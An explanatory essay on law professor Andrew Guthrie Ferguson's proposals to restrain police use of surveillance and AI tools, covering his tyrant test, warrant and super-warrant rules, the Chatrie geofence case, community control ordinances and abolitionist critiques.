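# Andrew Guthrie Ferguson's proposals for legal limits on AI-driven policing

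## Ferguson's work and the tyrant test

Andrew Guthrie Ferguson is a law professor at George Washington University who studies how police use of databases, sensors and artificial intelligence affects American criminal procedure. He was previously a supervising attorney at the Public Defender Service for the District of Columbia, which represents defendants who cannot afford a lawyer. He argues that police should use surveillance technology only under written law, with judges, local residents and individual lawsuits as checks, and that some private data should be off limits to police whatever the crime. His central rule, which he calls the tyrant test, is that lawmakers should assume whoever controls a police technology will abuse it, and should permit the technology only if the safeguards would still work.

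Ferguson's subjects have changed with police technology. In *Predictive Policing and Reasonable Suspicion* (2012), he asked what a court should do when an officer defends a street stop partly by citing a computer's forecast of crime on that block. *The Rise of Big Data Policing* (2017) broadened his focus to race, error and secrecy in data-driven police work. In 2021 he published two articles, *Facial Recognition and the Fourth Amendment* and *Surveillance and the Tyrant Test*, the second of which sets out the test. In 2025 he wrote about police reports drafted by language models. His latest book, *Your Data Will Be Used Against You* (2026), is about the evidence people create about themselves with phones, cars, watches and doorbells, and its conclusion returns to the tyrant test. The HBO comedian John Oliver cited the book in an August episode on police surveillance, according to GW Law's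 *Last Week Tonight With John Oliver Features Book* (2026).

### The tools and their spread

Facial recognition software compares a face in a photograph or video frame with stored photographs and returns likely matches. A license plate reader is a camera system that records passing plates, with the time and place, in a searchable database. Predictive policing software uses past data to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved. A real-time crime center is a control room where staff monitor and search cameras, plate readers, gunshot sensors and police databases together. AI report-writing software drafts an officer's report, typically from body camera audio.

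National counts are rough because almost 18,000 agencies buy their own equipment. The notes to *Flock is Just the Beginning*, a September 2026 Center for Humane Technology podcast episode with Ferguson, put the number of plate readers in the hundreds of thousands. Ferguson said in the episode that 300 American cities have real-time crime centers. The centers' national association gives the same figure, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, puts it at 150. Hendrix (2026), in *How to Apply the 'Tyrant Test' to Technology*, reported that the Department of Homeland Security listed more than 200 AI uses in operation or development, almost 40% more than the previous July. At least 23 involved facial recognition or other biometric identification.

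The Los Angeles Police Department has roughly 1,900 plate-reading cameras, most of them inside patrol cars, according to the Los Angeles Police Commission's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026). In August and September 2025, the cameras recorded 210,568,103 plates.

### The legal gap

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures and sets conditions for warrants. A warrant is a judge's written permission to search a particular place or seize particular things. To get one, an officer must swear to facts that amount to probable cause, which means, roughly, a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The Supreme Court has declined to put a number on that probability. In a 2026 interview with Sean Carroll, a physicist who hosts the podcast *Mindscape*, Ferguson said it was well under 51% and "probably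 more like in the 30s."

None of this protects anyone unless the police have "searched" something in the legal sense. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which FBI agents recorded a man's calls from a public phone booth, the test has been whether the police intruded on a reasonable expectation of privacy. Later cases narrowed what counts. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a bank customer had no such expectation in records the bank kept, because he had given the bank the information. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), it held that officers who followed a car with a radio beeper had not searched anything, because anyone could have watched the car on the road. By the reasoning of these two cases, police do not conduct a search when they use a plate reader, which records only what an officer on the corner could see, or when they obtain a customer's records from a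 phone company.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited both lines of reasoning. In a robbery investigation, the FBI had used a court order that required less than probable cause to obtain 127 days of phone company records showing which cell towers Timothy Carpenter's phone had used, nearly 13,000 location points. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that this was a search and that the government generally needs a warrant for such records. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that a long, cheap and nearly automatic record of someone's movements exposes far more than a walk down the street does, and that a phone's owner does not volunteer it in any meaningful way. The narrow ruling covered seven days or more of historical cell tower data, left the bank-records rule in place, and did not question conventional tools such as security cameras.

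So quantity now matters legally, but the law doesn't specify how much is too much for a network of plate readers or city cameras. Ferguson told Carroll that it was still an open question whether police need a warrant for home video stored on Google's or Amazon's servers. Congress could settle such questions by statute. Ferguson said that judges keep asking it to, but that it mostly has not.

### What the test asks

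The tyrant test does not depend on the courts to fill this gap. Ferguson developed it in contrast to three existing attitudes to police technology, which he calls lenses.

Under the trust lens, police decide which technology to use and how to use it, on the assumption that they know their work and mean well. Ferguson considers this the American default, and attributes it as much to inattention as to conviction.

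The trap lens is the view, based on the history of policing, that any new surveillance power will end up aimed at Black, brown and poor people, so the safe course is to deny it to the police. Ferguson built it from the arguments of abolitionists, who want police surveillance (and usually policing itself) ended rather than reformed, though he does not claim to speak for them.

Through the technocratic lens, the technology is acceptable only if detailed policies, public reporting and outside audits govern it. Ferguson has helped write such policies, and he thinks they are necessary but too weak, because a department that ignores them rarely faces consequences.

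His own test is whether someone has designed and put in place a structure of shared power that would curb a tyrant's use of the technology. The burden is on proponents to show that such checks have reduced the risks, rather than on critics to prove that abuse is likely. His proposed checks are a statute authorizing the tool before anyone uses it, written police rules with audits, a judge's approval for many searches, a say for local residents, and a right for individuals to sue. He would also put some private information off limits altogether.

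Ferguson calls the tyrant test "neither a judicial test nor a constitutional test." A judge would not apply it to decide a case, and a tool that fails it is not necessarily unconstitutional. It is a standard for legislators and the public to use when deciding whether police should have a tool at all. He borrows the Fourth Amendment's design and its suspicion of government power. British customs officers in the American colonies had legal authority to search homes under general warrants, which named no particular suspect or place. Slave patrols also had legal authority, as did the Southern police who later enforced the Black Codes, the laws that restricted freed people's movement and work after the Civil War. Ferguson concludes from this history that oppression can be lawful, so a statute or a policy alone does not satisfy him. He admits that the parallel is a guide rather than proof, since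 the founders had no professional police and the amendment's protections left out a great many people.

### Los Angeles and the LASER audit

Ferguson's evidence against police self-regulation comes mainly from Los Angeles and Chicago. In 2011 the Los Angeles Police Department started Operation LASER (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration) in one of its 21 geographic areas, and by 2018 it had extended the program to 16. Its designers compared it to laser surgery, with violent offenders as the tumors. One part of the program sent patrols to small zones with a history of gun crime. In the other, analysts scored people, giving five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, a prior arrest with a handgun, and a violent crime on their record, plus one point for every "quality police contact" in the past two years. The twelve highest scorers in an area became its Chronic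 Offenders. Officers were to get a bulletin with each one's photograph, address and vehicles, and could follow up with letters, door knocks and parole checks.

The contact points are an example of a problem Ferguson sees in such systems generally, where police activity feeds into a score that then justifies more police activity. Department staff said that only contacts involving a gun counted, but there was no written rule to that effect.

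After community groups criticized the program, the civilian Police Commission told its inspector general to examine it. The Los Angeles Police Commission's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) describes a scoring system that many officers bypassed. Of the 637 people in the database, 112 had zero points. Of the eight areas that the inspector general's staff visited, five chose people based on informal referrals from officers and two did not use the points at all. The program's guidance did not define a violent crime or a gang member. It advised that stops of people on the list should "in many situations" be constitutional and legal.

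Ferguson's summary is in places harsher than its source. He writes that 44% of the people on the list had one arrest or none, but that figure counts only arrests for violent crime, and only among the 255 people with itemized scores. He also cites the audit for the claim that LASER entrenched racial disparities. Black and Latino people made up 84% of the active list, which the inspector general found was close to their 83% share of arrests for serious violent crime. Arrests depend partly on where police look, so the comparison doesn't rule out bias in the program, but it provides no evidence that the list added a disparity of its own. The list also affected most people on it less than one might fear. When officers tried to find someone for a parole check or other contact, they failed about 70% of the time, and the inspector general could tie only one complaint and one lower-level use of force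 to the program.

The evidence that LASER worked was weak too. The consulting firm that had helped design it and received about $413,000 under the grants credited it with cutting homicides in the first area from 36 to 16 in a year. The inspector general compared 2017 with 2018 and found that violent crime fell 5% inside the patrol zones and 4% outside them, but he drew no conclusion from the difference. Police Magazine (2019) reported in April that Chief Michel Moore planned to scrap the offender list. Government Technology's *LAPD Pulls Plug on Another Data-Driven Crime Program* then reported the end of the whole program, which Ferguson dates to 2020.

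This is a strong case against trust, because the department ran a list of suspected violent offenders for seven years without settling the criteria for putting someone on it. It is a more awkward case against the technocratic lens, because an audit by an official oversight body led to the program's end. Ferguson replies that activists forced the audit. The city's plate readers support his argument better. Department policy calls for periodic audits of who searches the plate data, but the Los Angeles Police Commission's inspector general could find only one audit report, from 2022. In 2020 the state auditor had told the department to write data safeguards into its vendor contracts. Six years later there was still no written agreement on how Flock, a plate-reader company, handles data from the in-car cameras of another vendor, Axon. The inspector general recommended halting new cameras and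 contracts until the public has had a chance to comment.

### Is the worst ruler the right starting point?

Most police work is not tyranny, and a rule written to restrain a tyrant will hinder ordinary detectives, as Ferguson acknowledges. He calls the complaint that such rules would bring litigation, delay and stalled innovation "accurate," but accepts those consequences. In the introduction to his new book, published separately as *You Are a Warrant Away from Incrimination* (2026), he also acknowledges that this kind of data helps catch murderers and exonerate the innocent.

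The tyrant test's premise is most useful where a tool records everybody and keeps the record. In the two months when Los Angeles logged 210 million plates, alerts from the in-car cameras led to 337 recovered vehicles and 74 arrests, according to the department's admittedly incomplete records. An alert needs only a match as the car passes. The stored records are nearly all about drivers nobody was looking for. A homicide detective could use them to retrace a killer's route, and a hostile official could use them to learn who had parked outside a clinic or a union hall. When a city signs the contract, nobody can know who will be running those searches in ten years, so it seems prudent to plan for a hostile official. For a tool that stores little and covers few people, the same premise adds less protection but requires about as much paperwork, and weighing costs and benefits would probably work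 better.

A deeper difficulty is that the assumption, taken literally, defeats the remedy. A tyrant who controls the legislature can repeal the authorizing statute, and one who controls the courts will get the warrants, so the only sure protection would be never to collect the data, which is the trap lens again. The test makes sense against an official who abuses power but still loses lawsuits and obeys the judgments. Ferguson does not say how well he assumes institutions still function. He also sets no standard for how much reduction of risk is enough, and since courts do not apply the test, the legislature that wants the technology will often be the one judging whether its own safeguards are adequate.

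Events have made the premise look less far-fetched than it did in 2021, when Ferguson's tyrant was expressly a metaphor. He now writes of expanding federal power and politicized prosecutions. In an example he gave Carroll, the government treats protest against Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) as the crime of disrupting federal officers. It can then use that alleged crime to get a warrant for a protester's doorbell video, car location and phone, with every step lawful on paper. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), which offered Ferguson to reporters as an expert, described ICE as already extending its surveillance from immigration enforcement to critics and protesters.

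Agencies other than the department that bought the equipment can also abuse it. According to an October 2025 report by the University of Washington's Center for Human Rights, cited in the Los Angeles Police Commission's review, a Flock pilot program let federal agencies search local police departments' license plate data without those departments' knowledge. California law already barred its police from sharing such data with federal agencies. Santa Cruz, Mountain View and other cities have since canceled their Flock contracts. This is the best evidence for Ferguson's starting point, because a city that considered only whether it trusted its own police chief would have missed the risk of abuse by outside agencies.

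A city that applies the test can refuse to collect plate data, but it cannot regulate ICE's own facial recognition by local ordinance. Congress would have to pass the statute Ferguson wants for that. Perhaps for this reason, his latest version of the test extends beyond government. Ferguson now writes that a technology that fails the test "should not be sold or used." He sees no reason why anyone but the user should be able to open a sensor's data, or why a company should have to keep it. On that reading, the maker of a car or a pacemaker would have to show, before selling it, that a prosecutor could not use its records against the owner.

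## Warrants, limits on use, and data closed to police

Ferguson wants legislatures to enact limits on police searches that get stricter as the searches reveal more. Police would need an ordinary warrant to look for one suspect. Closer tracking would require a super warrant, which is a court order with stricter conditions. Some private data would be closed to police even with a judge's approval.

### Ordinary warrants and super warrants

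In *Facial Recognition and the Fourth Amendment*, Ferguson (2021) proposed limits on facial recognition that would vary with how police use it. He would ban generalized face surveillance, the scanning of everyone who passes a camera. Police would need a probable cause warrant to identify one face, such as a burglar's in a shop's video. They would have to meet a standard like the one for wiretaps to track a person's face through a camera network, unless the legislature banned such tracking.

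Ferguson would also require police to get a warrant for data from smart devices, whether they seek it from the owner or from a company. Investigators already get warrants for GPS trackers and for devices that imitate cell towers to locate phones, so they know the procedure. Probable cause, Ferguson writes, "is not terribly protective," but it requires the officer to write down the grounds for suspicion before the search.

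Ferguson models his super warrant on the federal Wiretap Act of 1968. Under that act, investigators who want to listen to someone's calls must show probable cause, explain why no other method will work, and say how long they will listen and how they will avoid recording irrelevant conversations. Ferguson's version would let police use the technology only if a judge approves, the crime is a serious violent felony, and an investigation without it has already failed.

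Ferguson concedes that wiretaps have kept expanding and that approval has become routine. He replies that the oversight is still stronger than for an ordinary warrant, and much stronger than for these tools now, which police usually use without any warrant. That is true, but the three conditions are not equally reliable. A judge can check the felony condition from the alleged crime alone, and it would rule out shoplifting and most protest offenses however good the evidence was. The judge has no such check on what else the police tried, because only they know. A wiretap also takes hours of an investigator's time, which discourages casual requests, while a database search takes seconds. If judges came to approve super warrants routinely, the felony condition would be the main remaining limit.

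In slides for a Privacy Week talk in May, Ferguson (2026) extended the wiretap model to personal data in general with "WALL," a Wiretap Act-like law. He labeled it the weak option for legislators. The strong option is a prohibition that would work like a legal privilege.

### Searching a database that never stops recording

Police need a specific target to get a probable cause warrant, but they suspect almost none of the drivers whose plates a license plate reader records. If the law required probable cause to collect each plate number, the cameras would have to come down. Ferguson recognizes that such a rule would effectively ban any system that is always on, so he proposes a use restriction instead, under which the system may record but police need a warrant to search the stored data. Fourth Amendment law mostly concerns how the government gets information, not what it does with it afterward,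 so he would put this rule in the statute that authorizes the system.

In his example, a bank teller reads the plate of a robber's getaway car. The detective would have to show a judge probable cause that a crime took place, which the teller's statement supplies, and probable cause that the database contains something useful about it. A working plate reader on the street the robber took would probably satisfy the judge. If the nearest reader was across town, or the department had already deleted that week's records, the request would fail even if the robbery was certain.

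The same rule would stop an officer from browsing the records for cars with odd travel patterns, listing everyone who parked near a mosque during Friday prayers, or looking up an ex-wife's car. The officer could not name a crime for any of these searches and explain why the records would help solve it. Ferguson accepts that generalized surveillance with these tools "would almost never be allowed."

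The example doesn't resolve some harder cases. It involves stored records, not live alerts, and requiring a separate warrant for every alert would be unworkable. If the teller had seen only a gray sedan, the detective would want a list of every gray sedan that passed within five blocks in the next ten minutes. That request seems to meet both requirements because the robber's car is probably on the list, but nearly everyone on it is innocent.

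Ferguson's text is inconsistent about whether police may collect location data in bulk. Just after the robbery example, he writes that "mass collection of geolocational data" would be disallowed because it has no individual target. But the detective in that example needs a license plate database to search, and such a database is a mass collection of that kind. Ferguson more plausibly means to forbid untargeted searches but tolerate the recording. In that case, the records remain, and drivers are protected only as long as the statute stays in force and the department obeys it.

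### Geofence warrants and the limits of judges

Ferguson also makes proposals for judges, who could act where legislatures have not. One is informational security, the idea that the Fourth Amendment should protect the data from a home, a body or a belonging wherever it protects the thing itself. A smart thermostat's record of when a family sleeps would then have the same protection as the bedroom, even when stored on a company's server.

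Ferguson's other proposal, in *Digital Rummaging* (2024), is a test for whether police are rummaging. He argues that the Fourth Amendment's framers feared officials who searched people's private things without limit, looking for something incriminating. A judge would ask whether police are seeking otherwise secure information in an overbroad or unparticularized way, and would look for four harms: arbitrary power; a justified search that spreads beyond its justification; intrusion on homes, papers, persons or effects; and exposure of embarrassing private facts. Rummaging in this sense counts as a search and is unreasonable, so it could be unconstitutional even with a warrant.

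He applies the test to cameras that police mount on poles to watch a house for a year or more. Courts using the usual test consider whether anyone can expect privacy at a front door that the whole street can see, whereas under his they would consider whether police had set any limit on what they were looking for. Natalie Ram, who reviewed his work for the online law journal Jotwell, notes that he might still accept such cameras under a carefully drawn warrant, with a time limit and rules to minimize irrelevant material.

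The Supreme Court faced a version of the gray sedan problem in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, apparently while talking on a cell phone. Police could not identify him from witnesses or video. Twenty-five days later they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on every phone in a certain area at a certain time. They sent the warrant to Google, whose Location History service logged a phone's position about every two minutes.

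The warrant had three steps. Google first produced anonymous records for all phones within 150 meters of the credit union from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after. The records covered 19 users, according to Scientific American's *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail*. Officers then picked some of these users and got two hours of each one's movements, both within and beyond that radius. Finally, they chose which users to identify and got three names, including Okello Chatrie's. Federal prosecutors charged him with the robbery.

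On June 29, six of the nine justices agreed that the police had conducted a search. *Carpenter* had left open whether obtaining fewer than seven days of phone location records would be a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, answered that question by rejecting the government's argument that two hours of data was too little to count. She also rejected the argument that Chatrie gave up his privacy by letting Google keep the data. She likened Location History to the emails and photographs that people store with Google and still consider their own. That comparison should help anyone who argues that police need a warrant for home video on a company's server.

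The Court did not decide whether this warrant was valid and sent that question back to the federal appeals court. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held at least the last two steps unlawful, because the officers chose whom to look at more closely without going back to the magistrate. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* called the decision important but narrow, because the Court did not say whether any geofence warrant could be valid.

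Orin Kerr (2026), a Stanford law professor, had argued in support of the government, in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, that a geofence warrant is lawful if its time and area are narrow enough. He thought the first step of the warrant in this case met that standard but was unsure about the second. Ferguson had been more doubtful. According to Ram's account of an article Ferguson wrote before the decision, even the first step troubled him, because Google had to scan its whole location database to find the phones in the circle. He compared such warrants to the general warrants of the colonial era, and thought stricter drafting might only "slightly alleviate" the problem.

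He still called the ruling "a major win for Fourth Amendment privacy" in CyberScoop's *Supreme Court delivers 'major win' for tech privacy in Chatrie ruling* (2026). He told Scientific American that it "plants the seeds" for requiring warrants for other mass surveillance, such as real-time crime centers. But the ruling may not extend to other surveillance, such as plate readers, which record only what is on the road. Kagan relied heavily on the fact that people carry phones everywhere, including into homes and doctors' offices, and the records from the second step showed trips to private residences, a school and a hospital.

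*Chatrie* also exposes a gap in the super warrant. Armed robbery is a serious violent felony, the police had already tried witnesses and video, and a magistrate had approved the request, so the investigation arguably met all three of Ferguson's conditions. None of them limits how many innocent people a search may include. His objection to untargeted searches and his theory of rummaging do cover that problem, but a legislature that copied only the three conditions would leave it unaddressed.

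Ferguson worries that warrants in general work "less as a shield than a key." He points out that some of the magistrates who sign them are not lawyers and that police control everything in the application. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a review of Kerr's book on digital searches, describes a case that supports this concern. A Louisiana detective used facial recognition software to identify a man named Reid, then applied for a warrant to arrest him. The application left out the software and cited "a credible source." A judge signed it, and Reid spent six days in a Georgia jail before police realized they had the wrong man. Ferguson's rule would have required the detective to get an earlier warrant for the face search, which would have put the use of the software on record. The rule would not stop a detective who was willing to run the search without a warrant.

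Policy advocate J. B. Branch makes a related criticism in "Incriminating Ourselves," a review of the new book in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Branch argues that the warrants and judicial oversight Ferguson relies on are only as good as the judges and lawyers who apply them, and that Ferguson should have said more about how judges misunderstand new technology and how to train them. Ferguson acknowledges that "judges are not technologists." Training might have helped the magistrate in *Chatrie* notice that the warrant set no criteria for narrowing the list of phones, but it would not have helped the judge in Reid's case, who did not know that any technology was involved.

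### Data that no warrant can reach

Closing a category of data to police avoids this problem, because the protection does not depend on what a judge knows or is willing to sign. Ferguson explained why he wants such a category in an interview with his colleague Daniel Solove, published on Solove's site TeachPrivacy. Detectives suspected a man of burning down his own house for the insurance money. They got a warrant for his pacemaker data, which his doctor's office held, and used his heartbeat to disprove his story. Ferguson says the detectives followed the rules and did nothing wrong, but he wants to change the rules so that police could not get such intimate data even for a criminal investigation. A super warrant requirement might also have stopped these detectives if the judge did not count insurance arson as a violent felony, but it would not have stopped them in a murder case.

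In 2021 Ferguson suggested denying police access to documents on home computers and smartphones, along with smart-device records of intimate habits or of questions people ask at home. The case for this would be strongest where the data revealed someone's politics, religion or family life. He did not draw exact lines and admitted that doing so would be hard.

The privilege on Ferguson's 2026 slides is a more familiar legal device. What a client tells a lawyer in confidence generally stays out of court even when it would be useful evidence, and Ferguson would give "sensitive digital communications" similar protection. This looks narrower than the 2021 list, since a heartbeat, for example, is not obviously a communication. One advantage over a flat ban is that the person a privilege protects can usually waive it, so a suspect whose messages proved an alibi could still produce them. A defendant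 whose proof was on somebody else's phone would not have that option.

Ferguson finds a precedent for closing data to police entirely in two lawsuits from the 1760s. Agents of the British government searched the homes of two of its critics, John Wilkes and John Entick, for proof that they had written seditious attacks on the king, and carried off private papers. Both men sued and won. In *Entick v. Carrington* (1765), Lord Camden condemned the search of Entick's papers and added that English law allowed no search for papers even to convict a murderer or a rapist. American revolutionaries admired the decision. The US Supreme Court relied on it in *Boyd v. United States* (1886), its first lengthy interpretation of the Fourth Amendment, to hold that the government could not force a business to hand over its invoices in a tax case. Although no officer had entered a building, the Court said that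 the offense lay in invading a person's security, liberty and property, and that breaking doors and rummaging in drawers only made it worse.

Ferguson concludes that the law once put some private papers beyond the government's reach even when it had a warrant and good grounds for suspicion. He does not claim that this is still the law, since later decisions abandoned most of *Boyd*, including its premise that the government may seize contraband or stolen goods but not things that are merely evidence. He acknowledges that historians and judges dispute every account of the amendment's original meaning. He therefore offers the history as a model for statutes, because a legislature can close a category of data to police without persuading a court that the Constitution requires it.

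The cases are good precedent for treating private papers with special caution, but weaker precedent than Ferguson suggests for closing them to police completely. He writes that the agents in both cases had a "signed judicial warrant," but by his own account the warrant for Wilkes's papers came from Lord Halifax, the secretary of state, and Camden objected to a power that the secretary of state had "assumed." Requiring an independent judge's approval could stop a minister from authorizing searches of his own critics. Camden's remark about murder supports Ferguson's broader reading. But even under *Boyd*, the government could seize stolen papers, obscene books and criminal libels, according to a source Ferguson cites.

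Closing some data to police would hinder investigations of serious crimes. If documents on a phone were off limits, police could not read a murderer's notes on how to hide the body. Ferguson calls the idea "radically privacy-protective" and expects police to hate it, but he would close some kinds of data however much that hindered law enforcement. He argues that the founding generation accepted a similar hindrance when the suspected crime was a political attack on the king, and that governments change what counts as a crime. In his new book's introduction, he imagines two students who drive to another state for an abortion that is a crime in their own state. A web search, the car's navigation system and their phones' location records are enough to convict them.

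That answer is persuasive for acts that one legislature punishes and the next permits, but much less so for murder, which no legislature is likely to legalize. A compromise would close the data for everything except the gravest violent crimes, but that is roughly the WALL, and it would give a hostile prosecutor a reason to allege one.

Companies can close data to police without a statute. Google received more than 11,000 geofence warrants in 2020. In July 2025 it moved Location History from its servers to users' devices, and it told the Supreme Court that it could no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Ferguson said in Bolts' *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once Surveillance* (2026) that people can keep such data from being used against them only if companies destroy it or encrypt it so that even the companies cannot retrieve it. He added that most companies have little reason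 to do so because they collect the data to sell it. Google's change also has the drawback that critics of closed data fear. If a robber left only a phone's trail today, the Midlothian police could not get it from Google.

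## Public approval, community control and the abolitionist objection

Warrants limit what police can do with a tool they already have. Ferguson also wants the public to decide whether police get the tool at all, through an authorizing statute and a vote by local residents.

### What the statute would require

Police often buy technology without elected officials knowing. Seattle's police, for example, bought drones and a camera network without telling the city council. Ferguson proposes forbidding every surveillance tool until a written law permits it. A police chief who wanted facial recognition would have to argue for it in public before starting even a pilot project.

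The department would then have to publish binding rules for the tool, train officers in its limits and certify that it is accurate and effective. Reviewers would examine the risks to civil rights and civil liberties before anyone used it. Auditors would check its use afterward and report to the legislature and the public. Ferguson concedes that such rules concentrate control in the people who write them, but he wants them anyway, partly because plaintiffs and campaigners can use them.

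Narrow audits can miss a great deal. ShotSpotter, a company whose microphones detect gunfire, hired New York University's Policing Project to review its system's privacy risks. The reviewers recommended storing audio for 30 hours instead of 72, hiding the sensors' locations from police and avoiding sites such as churches and clinics. They did not examine the system's accuracy, or how officers behave when they arrive expecting a gunman. The MacArthur Justice Center, a legal advocacy group, later counted more than 40,000 deployments in Chicago over 21 months in which police found no evidence of gunfire. The privacy review would have satisfied a law that required only "an audit", but Ferguson's statute would also require evidence on civil rights and effectiveness, the areas where the problems were.

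The statute would also require proof, before adoption, that a tool does not discriminate by race, even through neutral-looking stand-ins for race. After adoption, auditors would check for unequal effects, and residents could sue over them. Ferguson says such testing is feasible and cites federal tests of facial recognition, which can show whether software makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist, found error rates as high as 35% for darker-skinned women in commercial face-analysis software. But equal error rates would not rule out discrimination, because police could put a perfectly accurate camera only in Black neighborhoods. Ferguson does not say whether a tool must be equally accurate for everyone, affect everyone equally, or only avoid worsening existing disparities.

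The right to sue is meant to help enforce the rest of the statute. Individuals and community groups could go to court if police exceeded their authorization, broke their own policy, violated constitutional rights or discriminated by race. A court could stop the practice, award damages or both. The statute would provide for attorney fees and waive the immunity that often protects governments and officers from paying damages. It would also relax the rules on standing, which limit who may bring a case. Ferguson cites as a precedent an Illinois law that lets residents sue over the illegal collection of biometric data such as face scans.

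However, a driver whose plate an officer looked up without permission will usually never find out. As Ferguson acknowledges, even a driver who did find out would have to persuade a jury that the search was harmful. That is difficult when the only trace is a line in a log. Automatic notice and a fixed payment for each violation would help with both problems.

### Seattle, Oakland and the ACLU's model law

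Some cities already have a version of this system. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wrote a model bill, Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS), and Ferguson has campaigned for it. Under a CCOPS ordinance, the city council must approve each new surveillance technology, and some versions also require it to review existing ones. The police must supply an impact report, a use policy and annual audits, and the public gets a hearing. The model bill also protects whistleblowers and lets people sue. By 2021, more than twenty jurisdictions had adopted some form of democratic check on new surveillance technology.

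Seattle passed an ordinance covering surveillance by every city department after a scandal over drones and cameras. Each new tool needs a report on its effects on privacy and on different communities, then public meetings, a comment period and a council vote. The city hired a chief privacy officer with a staff of specialists to handle the reviews, but there were so many technologies that the reviews still fell well behind.

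Oakland's system grew out of opposition to the Domain Awareness Center, a planned hub for cameras and other sensors. Organizers led by Brian Hofer won a permanent Privacy Advisory Commission, which studies surveillance tools, holds hearings and advises the city council. The commission has written policies for the use of drones and devices that imitate cell towers, and helped persuade the city to ban facial recognition.

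Ferguson objects partly because reports and audits are expensive and few organizations have the expertise to produce them for thousands of agencies. Specialists do most of the work, so the people whom police watch most closely have little influence. Above all, he asks what a council can do if the police fail to deliver a required report. New York City's law made its police department publish policies for dozens of previously secret tools, but it has no real enforcement mechanism. He concludes that the first reforms brought "gains in transparency but not necessarily a limitation on police power."

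That judgment is fair to New York's law but less fair to the ACLU's model, which already includes a right to sue with attorney fees. Oakland is also a counterexample, since a commission that could only advise helped bring about an outright ban. Ferguson mainly adds to the ACLU's model the warrant rules, the proof on race, the closed categories of data and a veto for residents.

Atlanta's 2026 ordinance shows how a city can weaken such a law before passing it. In August, Bruce's *Atlanta’s surveillance network keeps growing. Hear what the people are saying* (2026) urged the city to adopt a CCOPS ordinance. A council member had proposed a surveillance ordinance that summer, but by late November it gave much of the control to the mayor's office and the police. Shedlock's *Atlantans Are Organizing Against Mass Surveillance. City Leaders Need to Listen* (2026), written for the ACLU of Georgia,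 objected that the proposal's monthly audits seemed optional and that it no longer included remedies for improperly collected data. In December, the council unanimously passed an ordinance with public inventories, impact reports and regular audits, according to Focal News' *Atlanta City Council Unanimously Approves Sweeping Surveillance Oversight Ordinance* (2026). If the final text kept the November terms, Atlanta adopted the parts of the model that inform the public but dropped the remedies that would have penalized violations.

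Other cities are using looser forms of public control. Redwood City, California, is setting up a temporary group to advise it on license plate readers, according to DeFlock The USA's *Redwood City Forms Advisory Group on License Plate Cameras* (2026). The same campaign site's *When Voters Get a Say, Surveillance Tech Loses* (2026) relayed a report by the Electronic Frontier Foundation that voters were rejecting surveillance technology at the ballot box. *Cities have power over surveillance technology* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a former police chief who advised cities to start by following the money. That advice fits because so many decisions in this field are purchases, and a council can refuse to renew a contract without passing a new ordinance.

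### The surveillance jury

Ferguson's most unusual proposal is to let a panel of residents make the final decision. His model is the grand jury, in which citizens decide whether a prosecutor may bring a serious charge. Grand juries in colonial America also levied taxes and allocated money for public works, and he wants to recover some of that independence.

Ferguson proposes that a city summon 23 residents of a small district at random, as courts summon jurors. They would approve or reject the technology for their area, with advice from technologists, lawyers and researchers. A rejection would stand until it was reconsidered, even if the legislature had authorized the tool. Ferguson answers the complaint that this would be slow and inefficient by arguing that the founders designed juries to get in the government's way.

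Ferguson is less clear about who votes. In one passage the 23 residents decide with guidance from experts, while in another experts and residents decide together, on a body like Oakland's commission with some members chosen by lottery. He concedes that judges and prosecutors have co-opted the modern grand jury. A surveillance jury that heard only from the police and the vendor could be co-opted too, so it would be safer to give residents all the votes and let opponents of the tool call their own experts.

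Ferguson does not specify a voting rule either, and with 23 jurors, chance matters a good deal. Suppose that 55% of a district's residents favor a camera network, that jurors vote as they would have before hearing any evidence, and that a simple majority decides. A randomly selected panel would still reject the network about 31% of the time, and two neighboring districts with identical opinions would reach opposite decisions about 43% of the time. Deliberation could change those odds in either direction, but chance would still account for some of the apparent differences in local preference.

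Ferguson accepts that one neighborhood might allow a networked camera system and the next might ban it. That seems workable for a gunshot sensor or a camera on one corner, but it is much harder for plate readers. Suppose Eastside approves plate readers and Westside refuses them. Westside's residents still drive through Eastside to get to work, and the cameras record them there, although they had no vote on Eastside's panel. Police could also put readers on every Eastside street that leads to Westside and log nearly everyone who enters or leaves Westside. Eastside's residents could object too, because the network they approved loses track of a robber who drives into Westside.

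The statute could prohibit cameras aimed at a district's borders and limit searches for cars registered in a district that refused. But a rule based on registration would protect a Westside resident who commits a robbery in Eastside, and it wouldn't protect a Westside resident driving a borrowed car. A citywide panel would be a better judge of any system whose value depends on connecting places. But it would sacrifice much of what Ferguson wants from small districts, since the neighborhoods that police watch least could outvote those they watch most.

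### Why abolitionists reject oversight

Abolitionists think a better approval process would make the problem worse. Ferguson quotes several of them at length. Hamid Khan, who founded the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition in Los Angeles, said his group considers any policy on transparency, accountability or oversight "a template for mission creep." Khan argued that once the government has declared a kind of surveillance legitimate, it can expand that surveillance.

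The coalition's 2020 essay *Fuck the Police, Trust the People* argues that rules on surveillance leave policing "more powerful, more lawful, and more difficult to dismantle." It says the rules make surveillance look like a mostly acceptable activity that sometimes goes too far, which hides its origins in slave patrols and the suppression of dissent. Public hearings then let police claim that the community approved. Lawyers and elite institutions gain influence over the system, and police put more staff and money into getting around the rules. Critical Resistance, a prison abolition group, makes a similar argument about civilian oversight boards, some of which develop an interest in their own survival.

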